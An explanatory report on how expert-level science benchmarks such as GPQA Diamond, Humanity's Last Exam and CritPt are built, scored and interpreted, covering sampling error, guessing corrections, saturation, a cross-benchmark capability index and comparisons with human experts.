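# How expert-level science benchmarks are used to assess frontier AI capability

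## What expert-level science benchmarks are and how a score is produced

An expert-level science benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. The questions cover physics, chemistry, biology and related fields, and are hard enough to require graduate or research-level training. Researchers give the questions to an AI model, count the correct answers and report a percentage. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and international panels that advise governments cite them as evidence of what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) can do. The best known benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500. CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems, is closer to research.

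Readers usually draw two inferences from a benchmark score, and either can be wrong. If a model answers 95% of the 198 questions correctly, they may infer that it can reason about science like someone with a doctorate, and from this that it could speed up a laboratory's work or help somebody build a weapon. The first inference requires construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability its users say it measures. A model that had memorised the answer key would also get a high score, without having that ability. The second requires generalisation, meaning that performance carries over from benchmark questions to other questions, tasks and settings, including scientific work, most of which doesn't involve questions with an answer key.

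Researchers often treat a benchmark score as a measure of ability without comment. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu et al., 2026), for example, describes GPQA Diamond as a test of graduate-level scientific reasoning. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) are more careful about what a model could do with that ability. Their paper on HLE, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

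### Why general exams gave way to harder ones

The older standard was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that dates from September 2020, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* page in Codesota's benchmark catalogue. Leading models now score above 90% on it, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI reported when explaining why they wanted a new test. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the top models all score close to the highest attainable score, which is a little below 100% because some questions are faulty, and that differences of a few points between them can no longer be distinguished from luck.

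MMLU-Pro is a harder edition of MMLU with ten answer options per question. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, listed it under "legacy evaluations" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* documentation in November 2026, along with GPQA Diamond and the original versions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and CritPt. In their 2025 preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues hoped HLE would be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". In the version published in *Nature* a year later, they dropped the word "final" and promised a rolling edition with new questions.

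### The construction of GPQA, HLE and CritPt

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). They worked at New York University, Cohere and Anthropic, according to the blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* They built it for experiments on oversight, meaning how people can check the answers of an AI system that knows more than they do, and not to rank models. These experiments needed questions that experts can answer and clever outsiders cannot.

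Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's questions, each with four options, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled people from outside the field also tried, with full access to the web. The questions are called "Google-proof" because these non-experts mostly failed. The full collection has 546 questions, the main set 448 and the Diamond subset 198. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard page, a question qualified for the Diamond subset if both expert validators answered it correctly and most of the non-experts did not. No AI model was used in the selection. The two experts' agreement is some evidence that the answer key is right, and the non-experts' failure is some evidence that the question requires training.

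Nearly 1,000 subject experts around the world contributed questions to HLE. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, plus co-authorship for anyone whose question was accepted. Before human review, the submission system tested each question on the leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with two more for questions without images). An exact-match question, which requires a short typed answer, passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since a model might guess correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these over two rounds, though they did not have to verify every solution in full. The organisers kept 2,500 questions for the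 public set and held a private set in reserve.

About a quarter of the public questions are multiple choice, with five or more options. The rest need an exact answer. For example, the answer to one question is the number of paired tendons that a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Only 27% of the questions fall under physics, chemistry, or biology and medicine, while 41% are mathematics, so an overall HLE score reflects mathematics more than science. The organisers barred questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

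Removing questions that existing models answer correctly changes what a score means. The models used in the filter start near zero by construction, whatever they know about the subject. GPT-4o, for example, got 2.7% on the finished set. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge this and warn against treating small changes near zero as progress. The filter also keeps every question that all six models miss, though some of these may be obscure rather than deep, or have a wrong answer in the key.

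CritPt (Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test) responds to a different concern, that even difficult exam questions don't resemble research closely. For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 50 physicists to write new, unpublished problems based on their own research. Some problems alter a published result, some apply a known method to a particular system, and others supply a step that a paper skipped. Each took an average of more than 40 hours of expert effort and went through three or more rounds of revision. The team compares the difficulty to a warm-up exercise a supervisor might give a junior graduate student, a more modest claim than "research-level" may suggest. They also divided the 71 challenges into 190 smaller checkpoints and withheld the solutions to all but one challenge.

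A research problem does not usually come with an answer that a computer can check. Zhu and colleagues had to find ones that do, and then to rule out lucky guesses, because physics is full of results that come out at 0, 1/2 or π. The published example shows how they did it. It concerns a quantum error-detecting code, which spreads two logical qubits over four physical ones so that faults become noticeable. In the easiest checkpoint two gates each produce one entangled pair, and each gate fails with probability *p*, in one of 15 equally likely ways. Three of the 15 leave the pair as it was and 12 spoil it, so the chance that both pairs survive is

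(1 − 12*p*/15)².

The answer to the full challenge is 1 minus a ratio of two polynomials in *p*, with coefficients such as 2048/3375, so it is too specific to guess.

The CritPt team avoided selecting problems based on whether a particular model failed them. The team has since released a revised set of 70 problems, CritPt v2, which Artificial Analysis does filter by model results. It now counts only 40 of them towards its main index, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts.

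### One evaluation run

GPQA Diamond is about the simplest benchmark to run, but even its setup varies. The evaluator's software inserts a question and its four options into a prompt template, which is fixed text that tells the model to answer and in what format. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the templates in four popular programs and shows that all four differ. The programs also use different temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. One uses 0 by default, two use 0.5 and one uses 1.

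The model then writes out its reasoning, sometimes at great length. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs room for more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to do this test properly. Some companies that host the model cap its output below that, and a response that is cut off partway contains no answer. Epoch AI also found one host that ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason, so "low" and "high" gave the same performance. An evaluator who doesn't notice these hosting problems will wrongly attribute their effects to the model.

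Next, a small program finds the model's choice and grades it. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a developer's documentation of its own procedure, describes the usual method. The program strips out the reasoning, searches the remaining text for a line such as "Answer: C", and compares the letter with the answer key. The model gets full credit for the right letter and none for a wrong one, regardless of how well it reasoned.

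Typed answers need a more elaborate grader because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 0.5 and 1/2. HLE's organisers used another AI model, o3-mini, to judge whether each response matched the key, and instructed it not to solve the problem itself. Zhu and colleagues did not trust an AI grader with advanced physics, so CritPt uses a script. After a model finishes a problem, it receives a second prompt to copy its answer into a code template. The script then checks numbers against a tolerance set by the problem's author, tests algebraic expressions for equivalence, and runs any function on sample inputs. If an answer has several parts, all must be right.

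A score also depends on what the model is allowed to use. In the original CritPt tests, GPT-5 scored 5.7% with no tools, 10.6% when it could run code, and 12.6% when it could also search the web. Elicitation is the term for the prompts, tools, attempts and computing power an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance, and a percentage alone includes none of this information.

### Averaging over attempts

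Models do not give the same answer every time, so evaluators run the whole test repeatedly. Liquid AI samples each GPQA Diamond question five times and divides the number of correct answers by 990, the total number of answers. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times. The result is mean@k, the average accuracy over *k* attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. Zhu and colleagues add a stricter measure, which counts a problem as "consistently solved" if at least four of five attempts succeed.

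Their results for GPT-5 on the quantum error-detection challenge show how far these can diverge on a single problem:

| GPT-5 set-up | Correct attempts | mean@5 | pass@5 | Consistently solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | No |
| Code | 4 of 5 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| Code and web search | 2 of 5 | 40% | 100% | No |

Pass@k is the right measure when someone or something, such as a proof checker, can recognise the correct answer among several. Mean@k is the better guide for a user who will see only one answer and can't check it. Pass@k is close to useless on multiple-choice tests because repeated guessing scores well. If a model solves a question with probability *p* at each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Blind guessing among four options (*p* = 0.25) therefore has a 76% chance of success in five attempts.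 The labels also cause confusion, because Liquid AI and Artificial Analysis use "pass@1" for an average over several attempts, which is mean@k as defined here.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model scores 95% on GPQA Diamond. One question out of 198 is worth half a percentage point, so it missed about ten. A different 198 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates by how much. For a proportion *s* on *n* questions it is

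√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) = √(0.95 × 0.05/198) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so about 3 points up and 3 down, from 92% to 98%. (So near the top the interval is really a little lopsided. Wilson's formula, which allows for this, gives 91% to 97%.)

The error is larger in the middle of the scale, up to about 3.6 points at a score of 50%. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and with so few questions it could not tell that spread from chance. Rankings of the top models call for the same caution. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 95.3%, a difference of two questions.

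Repeating the test does not remove this uncertainty, because more attempts average out the model's inconsistency but still use the same 198 questions. In a comparison of its own results with those that developers report, Epoch AI gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 84.8%, almost exactly what the formula yields for a single run. Google had reported 86.4%, which is within one standard error of Epoch AI's result. The error bars on Epoch AI's charts extend one standard error each way, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide.

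HLE has a narrower 95% interval because it has more questions: about 1.7 points each way at a score of 25%. On the 40 hard problems of CritPt v2, each problem is worth 2.5 points. These intervals treat the questions as a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions, although the Diamond set was not chosen at random. They do not account for faulty questions or leaked answers, or show whether the questions represent science.

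### The correction for guessing

A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a test with four options. Let *w* be the share of questions to which it knows the answer, and suppose that it guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then

*s* = *w* + (1 − *w*)/4, which rearranges to *w* = (4*s* − 1)/3.

After correcting for guessing, a score of 36% implies that the model knew about 15% of the answers, and a score of 95% implies about 93%. The correction shrinks as scores rise, so the raw scores understate the improvement. People guess too, so the 34% that skilled non-experts with web access scored on GPQA is equivalent to knowing about 12% of the answers.

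The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which is rarely true of a person or a model. Someone who can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others will be right half the time, and the formula treats some of those correct guesses as full knowledge. A well-made wrong option can also attract test-takers who partly understand the question, and push their scores below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

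Guessing also affects low scores on HLE. Because 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options each, a model that knew nothing and guessed only on those could expect to score up to about 5%. GPT-4o scored lower, at 2.7%, only because the organisers had already removed most of the questions it happened to get right.

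## What the record of scores shows

In about three years, the best scores on GPQA Diamond went from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect. The longest series of scores from a single evaluator comes from Vals AI, which tests models independently of their developers and has run 138 of them on the benchmark. Its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard lists GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, at 30.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.5%. After the correction for guessing, these scores are about 7% and 94%. Vals AI gave the models no tools, only the question, an instruction to reason step by step and, in one of two set-ups, five worked examples.

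| Model | Release | Score (Vals AI) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022–23 | 30.6% | 1,290 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | 1,740 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | 5,010 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88.1% | 10,680 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 8,370 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% | 7,690 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September 2026 | 95.2% | 4,840 |

Gemini 3 Pro came 18 months after GPT-4o and scored 41 points higher. Since then the record has risen by less than five points, to 96.3%, which Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra. The slowdown is mostly due to the limited room left for improvement. Gemini 3 Pro missed 8.3% of the questions, so no later model could gain more than 8.3 points, and the answer key may be wrong on a few of those questions.

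HLE's record is shorter and harder to read. When the exam came out in early 2025, every model scored below 10%. Scale AI, one of the organisers, has gone on testing new models without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro led its ranking on 1 May 2026 with 46.4%, according to Wikipedia's article on the exam, and by the autumn the leader on Scale AI's leaderboard had 54.8%, give or take 1.9 points. The higher figures in circulation mostly come from developers, whose models could usually search the web and run code. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects these. (Zoom, the video-call company, has a system of its own on the list.)

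| Date | Model | Tools | Who ran the test | HLE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | No | Scale AI | 2.7% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | Yes | OpenAI | 26.6% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | Yes | xAI | 44.4% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Yes | OpenAI | 50.0% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Google | 51.4% |
| By May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Scale AI | 46.4% |
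| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Anthropic | 64.7% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | Anthropic | 65.0% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | No | Anthropic | 60.9% |

The scores in the last column were measured under different conditions, so they can't be read as a single series. Gemini 3.1 Pro has two scores, five points apart, because one test allowed tools and the other did not. Some developers report results only for the 2,158 questions without images, which tend to be easier for models. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on the full set and 50.7% on the text-only questions, so mixing the two would make the same model appear to have improved by about six points.

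### New models, longer reasoning and tools

A score can rise because the model is better, because it spends more computing power on each answer (inference compute), or because it has tools. Vals AI isolated the effect of inference compute by testing several models with their extended reasoning mode on and off. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.6% with the mode off and 85.9% with it on, while its token use rose from about 2,000 to 10,500 per question. The gain was four points for DeepSeek V3.2, eight for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 for Grok 4 Fast. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with the mode off, by five points, but it used about 6,300 tokens per question in both cases, so the switch can't have shortened its reasoning much.

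Vals AI's results also allow the opposite comparison, between different models that reason for about the same length. With extended reasoning off, Anthropic's models used between 1,600 and 2,000 tokens per question, but their scores rose by 20 points in about a year, from 59.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 to 67.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Some of the gain may still reflect extra computation, since Opus models are a larger class than Sonnet models and probably use more computation per token.

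Models set the latest records on GPQA Diamond without ever longer reasoning. GPT-5.2 used 23,600 tokens per question to reach 91.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.2% with about a fifth as many. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at its two highest effort settings, it scored 96.1% at the highest, slightly less than at the second-highest.

On HLE, extra computing power still helps. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which spend more of it on each answer, and reported these results with tools:

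| Generation | Release | Ordinary version | Pro version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.2% | 57.2% |

Each Pro version scored between 4.5 and 6.8 points higher than the ordinary version. Until March 2026, a new generation raised scores by more than that, so the ordinary GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored no higher than GPT-5.4 on this test, though it came out only seven weeks later.

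Tools add a similar amount. According to an online summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web, fetch pages and run code. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss HLE and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from one. With tools, the model could also use up to 3 million tokens, so some of the 7.9-point gain may come from working longer. For later models, Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI applications, reports gains of 7.0 points for Claude Opus 5, 6.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 4.1 for Claude Fable 5.1.

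Anthropic's best result with tools has barely changed since April 2026, while its best result without them has risen by four points. Stronger models may need to look up less than weaker ones did. The scores with tools may also be approaching the ceiling, which is the highest score a fully competent test-taker could get given the faulty questions.

### Developers' figures and independent runs

Since developers choose which results to publish, one might expect them to exaggerate. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond. It took one model from each of eight developers, the best for which it had a run of its own, and compared its result with the figure in the developer's paper, blog post or documentation. For Mistral, which had published no figure, it used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. The test statistic is the difference divided by the standard error of Epoch AI's score.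 For GPT-5 it is

*z* = (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 ≈ 0.55,

far short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

| Model | Developer's figure | Epoch AI's figure | Standard error | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
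| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the eight differences is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no signs that developers had inflated scores by sampling many answers and submitting the most common one. It notes that the comparison covers only GPQA Diamond and one model per developer, and would miss any systematic bias in Epoch AI's own procedure.

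The test also misses small overstatements. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer would have to overstate a score by four to six points before the test detected it. These standard errors are too large for this comparison, because they mostly reflect variation in which questions a benchmark includes, and Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198. Six of the seven figures that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average of all seven is 1.1 points higher. That could be chance or a small bias. Vals AI's results support chance, since its scores for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick are all within 0.7 points of the developers' own.

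Epoch AI's comparison stops in 2025. For later models, Vals AI's scores provide a rough check on the developers' figures, as listed by There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one point below Vals AI's score. OpenAI's 93.6% for GPT-5.5 is within half a point of Vals AI's score. Anthropic's 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 is four points, or eight questions, above Vals AI's 90.2%. A different effort setting might explain that gap.

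Developers report slightly higher scores on HLE than Artificial Analysis does. In the summer of 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, about two points below Anthropic's results without tools, even though Artificial Analysis uses only the text questions. The margin of error is also about two points.

### A score that belongs to two models

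A model's score can also depend on how evaluators treat refusals. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen each prompt for risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, a flagged question sent through the programming interface that most evaluators use gets a refusal unless the evaluator allows an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. Vals AI allowed this and recorded 93.2% on GPQA Diamond. When it counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.6%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

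The older model therefore supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. The combined score looks normal only because Opus 4.8 gets 92.4% on its own. Artificial Analysis (2026) also allowed the substitution and recorded it in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions from GPQA, HLE and a test of factual knowledge.

Neither number measures what the underlying model can do. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic states that Fable and Mythos are the same model and that Fable has stronger safeguards. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos. The 55.6% figure may be more relevant to an ordinary user, but it is far too low as a measure of what the technology makes possible.

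### What saturation means and how to measure it

By September 2026, 26 models on Vals AI's list had scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated. That term has often been used loosely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, as when five models all score 30% on a hard test, the benchmark is called stagnated. A new kind of model might still pull ahead on a stagnated test, but a saturated one leaves no room for that. The definition doesn't require models to match human experts, because a test can go on separating models well above that level.

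Their measure starts from the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ on a test of *n* questions. It divides the gap between them by an estimate of its standard error,

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/√[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*],

and turns the result into an index between 0 and 1, *S* = exp(−*R*²). If the top five are tied, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

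Vals AI's five best scores on GPQA Diamond run from 95.45% to 93.94%, a gap of about 1.5 points. If the effective sample size is the square root of the benchmark's 198 questions, or about 14, the standard error of that gap is about 8.4 points. *R*, the gap divided by its standard error, is then 0.18, and *S*, which equals exp(−*R*²), is 0.97. On Scale AI's HLE leaderboard, the top five scores run from 54.8% to 44.5%, which gives an *S* of 0.34.

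The formula has √*n* where the usual standard error has *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* so that the index would not depend too strongly on the size of the test, but this makes HLE's 2,500 questions count as only 50. With *n* instead, *S* falls to practically zero for HLE and to 0.64 for GPQA Diamond. The HLE result seems right, because the leading model is eight points ahead of the next and their confidence intervals are far apart. The index also uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so the index by itself can't show whether a benchmark has saturated or stagnated.

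The study reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. The final 60 benchmarks, all text-only, include GPQA and HLE. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

Surprisingly, the eight benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as the 52 public ones. If leaked answers were the main reason for rising scores, the private benchmarks should have been less saturated, though a comparison with only eight of them could miss a moderate difference. Tests that require a written answer were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

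Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that combined all the factors. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five, and the trend on its own was not statistically significant. The link with size is partly built into the index because, even under the square root, a larger *n* reduces the standard error and so lowers *S*, even if the models' scores stay the same.

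Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is not a fault in itself, because models that have mastered what a valid test measures should all score near the top. It becomes harmful when people keep using the test to rank those models.

### Retirement and replacement

Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis still publishes scores for it but has moved it to a legacy list, together with the original versions of HLE and CritPt. It moved HLE while the best models were still missing more than 40% of the questions.

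Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond in place of HLE. HLE-Diamond is a revised set of 1,000 questions, half of which test reasoning and half knowledge, and it counts for 10% of the company's main index, in the "general" category. The science category makes up 25% of the index. CritPt v2, a set of 40 hard problems, contributes 10 of those percentage points. The other 15 come from Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research workflows in which a model must work in a computer terminal until its results pass a set of tests. The index no longer includes multiple-choice science questions.

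HLE's organisers also released a new edition of HLE-Rolling, the regularly updated version of their exam, on 17 September 2026. They had corrected questions with the help of outside experts and replaced some easy ones with harder ones from the private set. Scale AI explained that researchers would need another test once models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling". Correcting the answer key tends to raise a good model's score and harder questions tend to lower it, so scores on the new edition are not comparable with older ones.

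Harder questions of the same kind may not last long either. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe as text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts a few hours at most, and are still beyond AI. It argues that new tests must give up at least one of these features. They could use images, require much longer work, accept answers that only people can judge, or pose problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI has taken the last approach with a set of open mathematical problems, using a program to check any proposed solution. The article acknowledges that such benchmarks take more time and money to make and produce fewer results that can be charted.

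### Joining tests into one scale

Retirement breaks the record into pieces. A model from 2023 has a GPQA Diamond score and no meaningful score on CritPt, and a model from late 2026 may have the reverse. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, proposed a way to join the pieces, and Epoch AI now applies it to new data as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

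P(correct) = logistic(*a*(*C* − *D*)) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with *a* = 1 and difficulty *D* = 0, a rise in capability from 0 to 1 lifts the expected score by 23 points, from 50% to 73%, while a rise from 2 to 3 lifts it by only 7 points, from 88% to 95%. On this view, the step on GPQA Diamond from Gemini 3 Pro's 91.7% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.5% reflects as large a gain in capability as a step from 50% to 66%.

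But small differences near the top are also less certain. The curve's steepness at a score *p* is *a* × *p*(1 − *p*), and the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing the second by the first gives the standard error of the capability estimate,

1/(*a*√(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*))).

For 198 questions and a slope of *a* = 1, the standard error of the capability estimate is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.33 at 95%. A nearly saturated test therefore still measures capability, but less than half as precisely as it did when models scored around 50%.

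A harder test extends the scale if some models have taken both it and the old test. Suppose a model scores 88% on the old test and 27% on a new one with the same slope. By the formula, its capability is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new test is 3 units harder. A later model that scores 95% on the old test and 50% on the new one is 3 units above the old test's difficulty, and one that scores 98% and 73% is 4 units above it. These two models differ by only 3 points on the old test but by 23 on the new one.

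Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once. Its *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and scores for 264 models. To make the numbers readable, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from an expected 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A benchmark with a steep slope distinguishes well between similar models but saturates quickly.

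Scores near 0% or 100% contain little information, so a model enters the index only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%. The index therefore depends on a steady supply of new, harder tests, because without them the best models would eventually have too few results in that range to qualify.

Ho and colleagues used an early version, which covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, to estimate that frontier capability was growing each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also estimated that developers needed around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. No single benchmark could support such estimates, because models pass through its useful range too quickly.

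The largest assumption is that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues call over-simplified. Two models with the same index may differ widely in chemistry and in programming, and the index doesn't show this. The method also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, from 0% to 100%. Random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test, so those scores need rescaling first. Errors in the answer key can also lower the maximum score. If the maximum is 96%, a model that answers every sound question correctly will appear to be 3.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty (for *a* = 1), however much better it really is.

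The index's units are defined only by the tests, so ten points do not correspond to a set amount of scientific ability. The published intervals show the uncertainty in a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose own scores have no uncertainty by definition. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of chance and of any one bad test, but not the effect of a weakness the tests share. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that few benchmarks capture the complexity of real work, and that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them across the board. Such tuning would still raise an index built from those benchmark scores.

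## How models are compared with human experts

The claim that AI models outperform scientists with doctorates dates from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and that o1 scored higher than they did. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect, only better at some of the problems a PhD should be able to solve.

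"PhD-level" can describe the training a question requires, the qualifications of the people who took the test, or the ability of the model. On GPQA, having a doctorate did not by itself lead to a high score. The "non-experts" had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields, and they scored 34%, only nine points above random guessing.

### The human scores on GPQA

A human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on the same questions under stated conditions. Six human scores for GPQA are in circulation. The paper by Zollicoffer and colleagues gives those for the full collection, and General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* lists the three for the Diamond subset. The latter also places groups of people on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built for models.

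| Score | Questions | Who answered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Full collection | Experts with a PhD in the question's field, or studying for one | Two experts per question |
| 74% | Full collection | The same experts | After discounting mistakes they recognised later |
| 34% | Full collection | People with a PhD in another field, or studying for one | Incentives to do well, unrestricted web access, over 30 minutes per question on average |
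| 81.2% | Diamond | GPQA's own experts | Two experts per question |
| 21.9% | Diamond | GPQA's own non-experts | As for the 34% |
| 69.7% | Diamond | Experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI | No details in OpenAI's announcement |

The 81.2% is based on about 400 answers, two for each of the 198 questions. The 69.7% is harder to judge because OpenAI did not say how many people it tested, what it paid them, how long they had or which tools they could use.

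The 74% figure for experts leaves out questions on which they later accepted that they had made a clear mistake, so nobody scored 74% under test conditions. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the figure as leaving out flawed questions, but the flaws were in the experts' answers. A model that misreads a question gets no such allowance. The 74% is therefore more useful as a sign of how often experts accept the answer key than as a score for a model to beat.

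### How selection raised the expert score

GPQA's experts did better on the Diamond subset partly because their own answers helped to decide which questions went into it. A small example shows how this works. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of answering each question in one half of a test correctly and a 50% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two experts try every question, and the organisers keep only the questions that both get right. They keep 0.8² = 64% of the easier half and 0.5² = 25% of the harder half. The two experts now have a perfect score on what remains, by construction. New experts who took the selected test would average

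(0.64 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5)/(0.64 + 0.25) ≈ 72%.

The new experts gain seven points because the remaining questions are easier for experts in general. In a real test, the filtering would also tend to remove questions with wrong answer keys. The original pair gain another 28 points only because the organisers removed every question that either of them got wrong.

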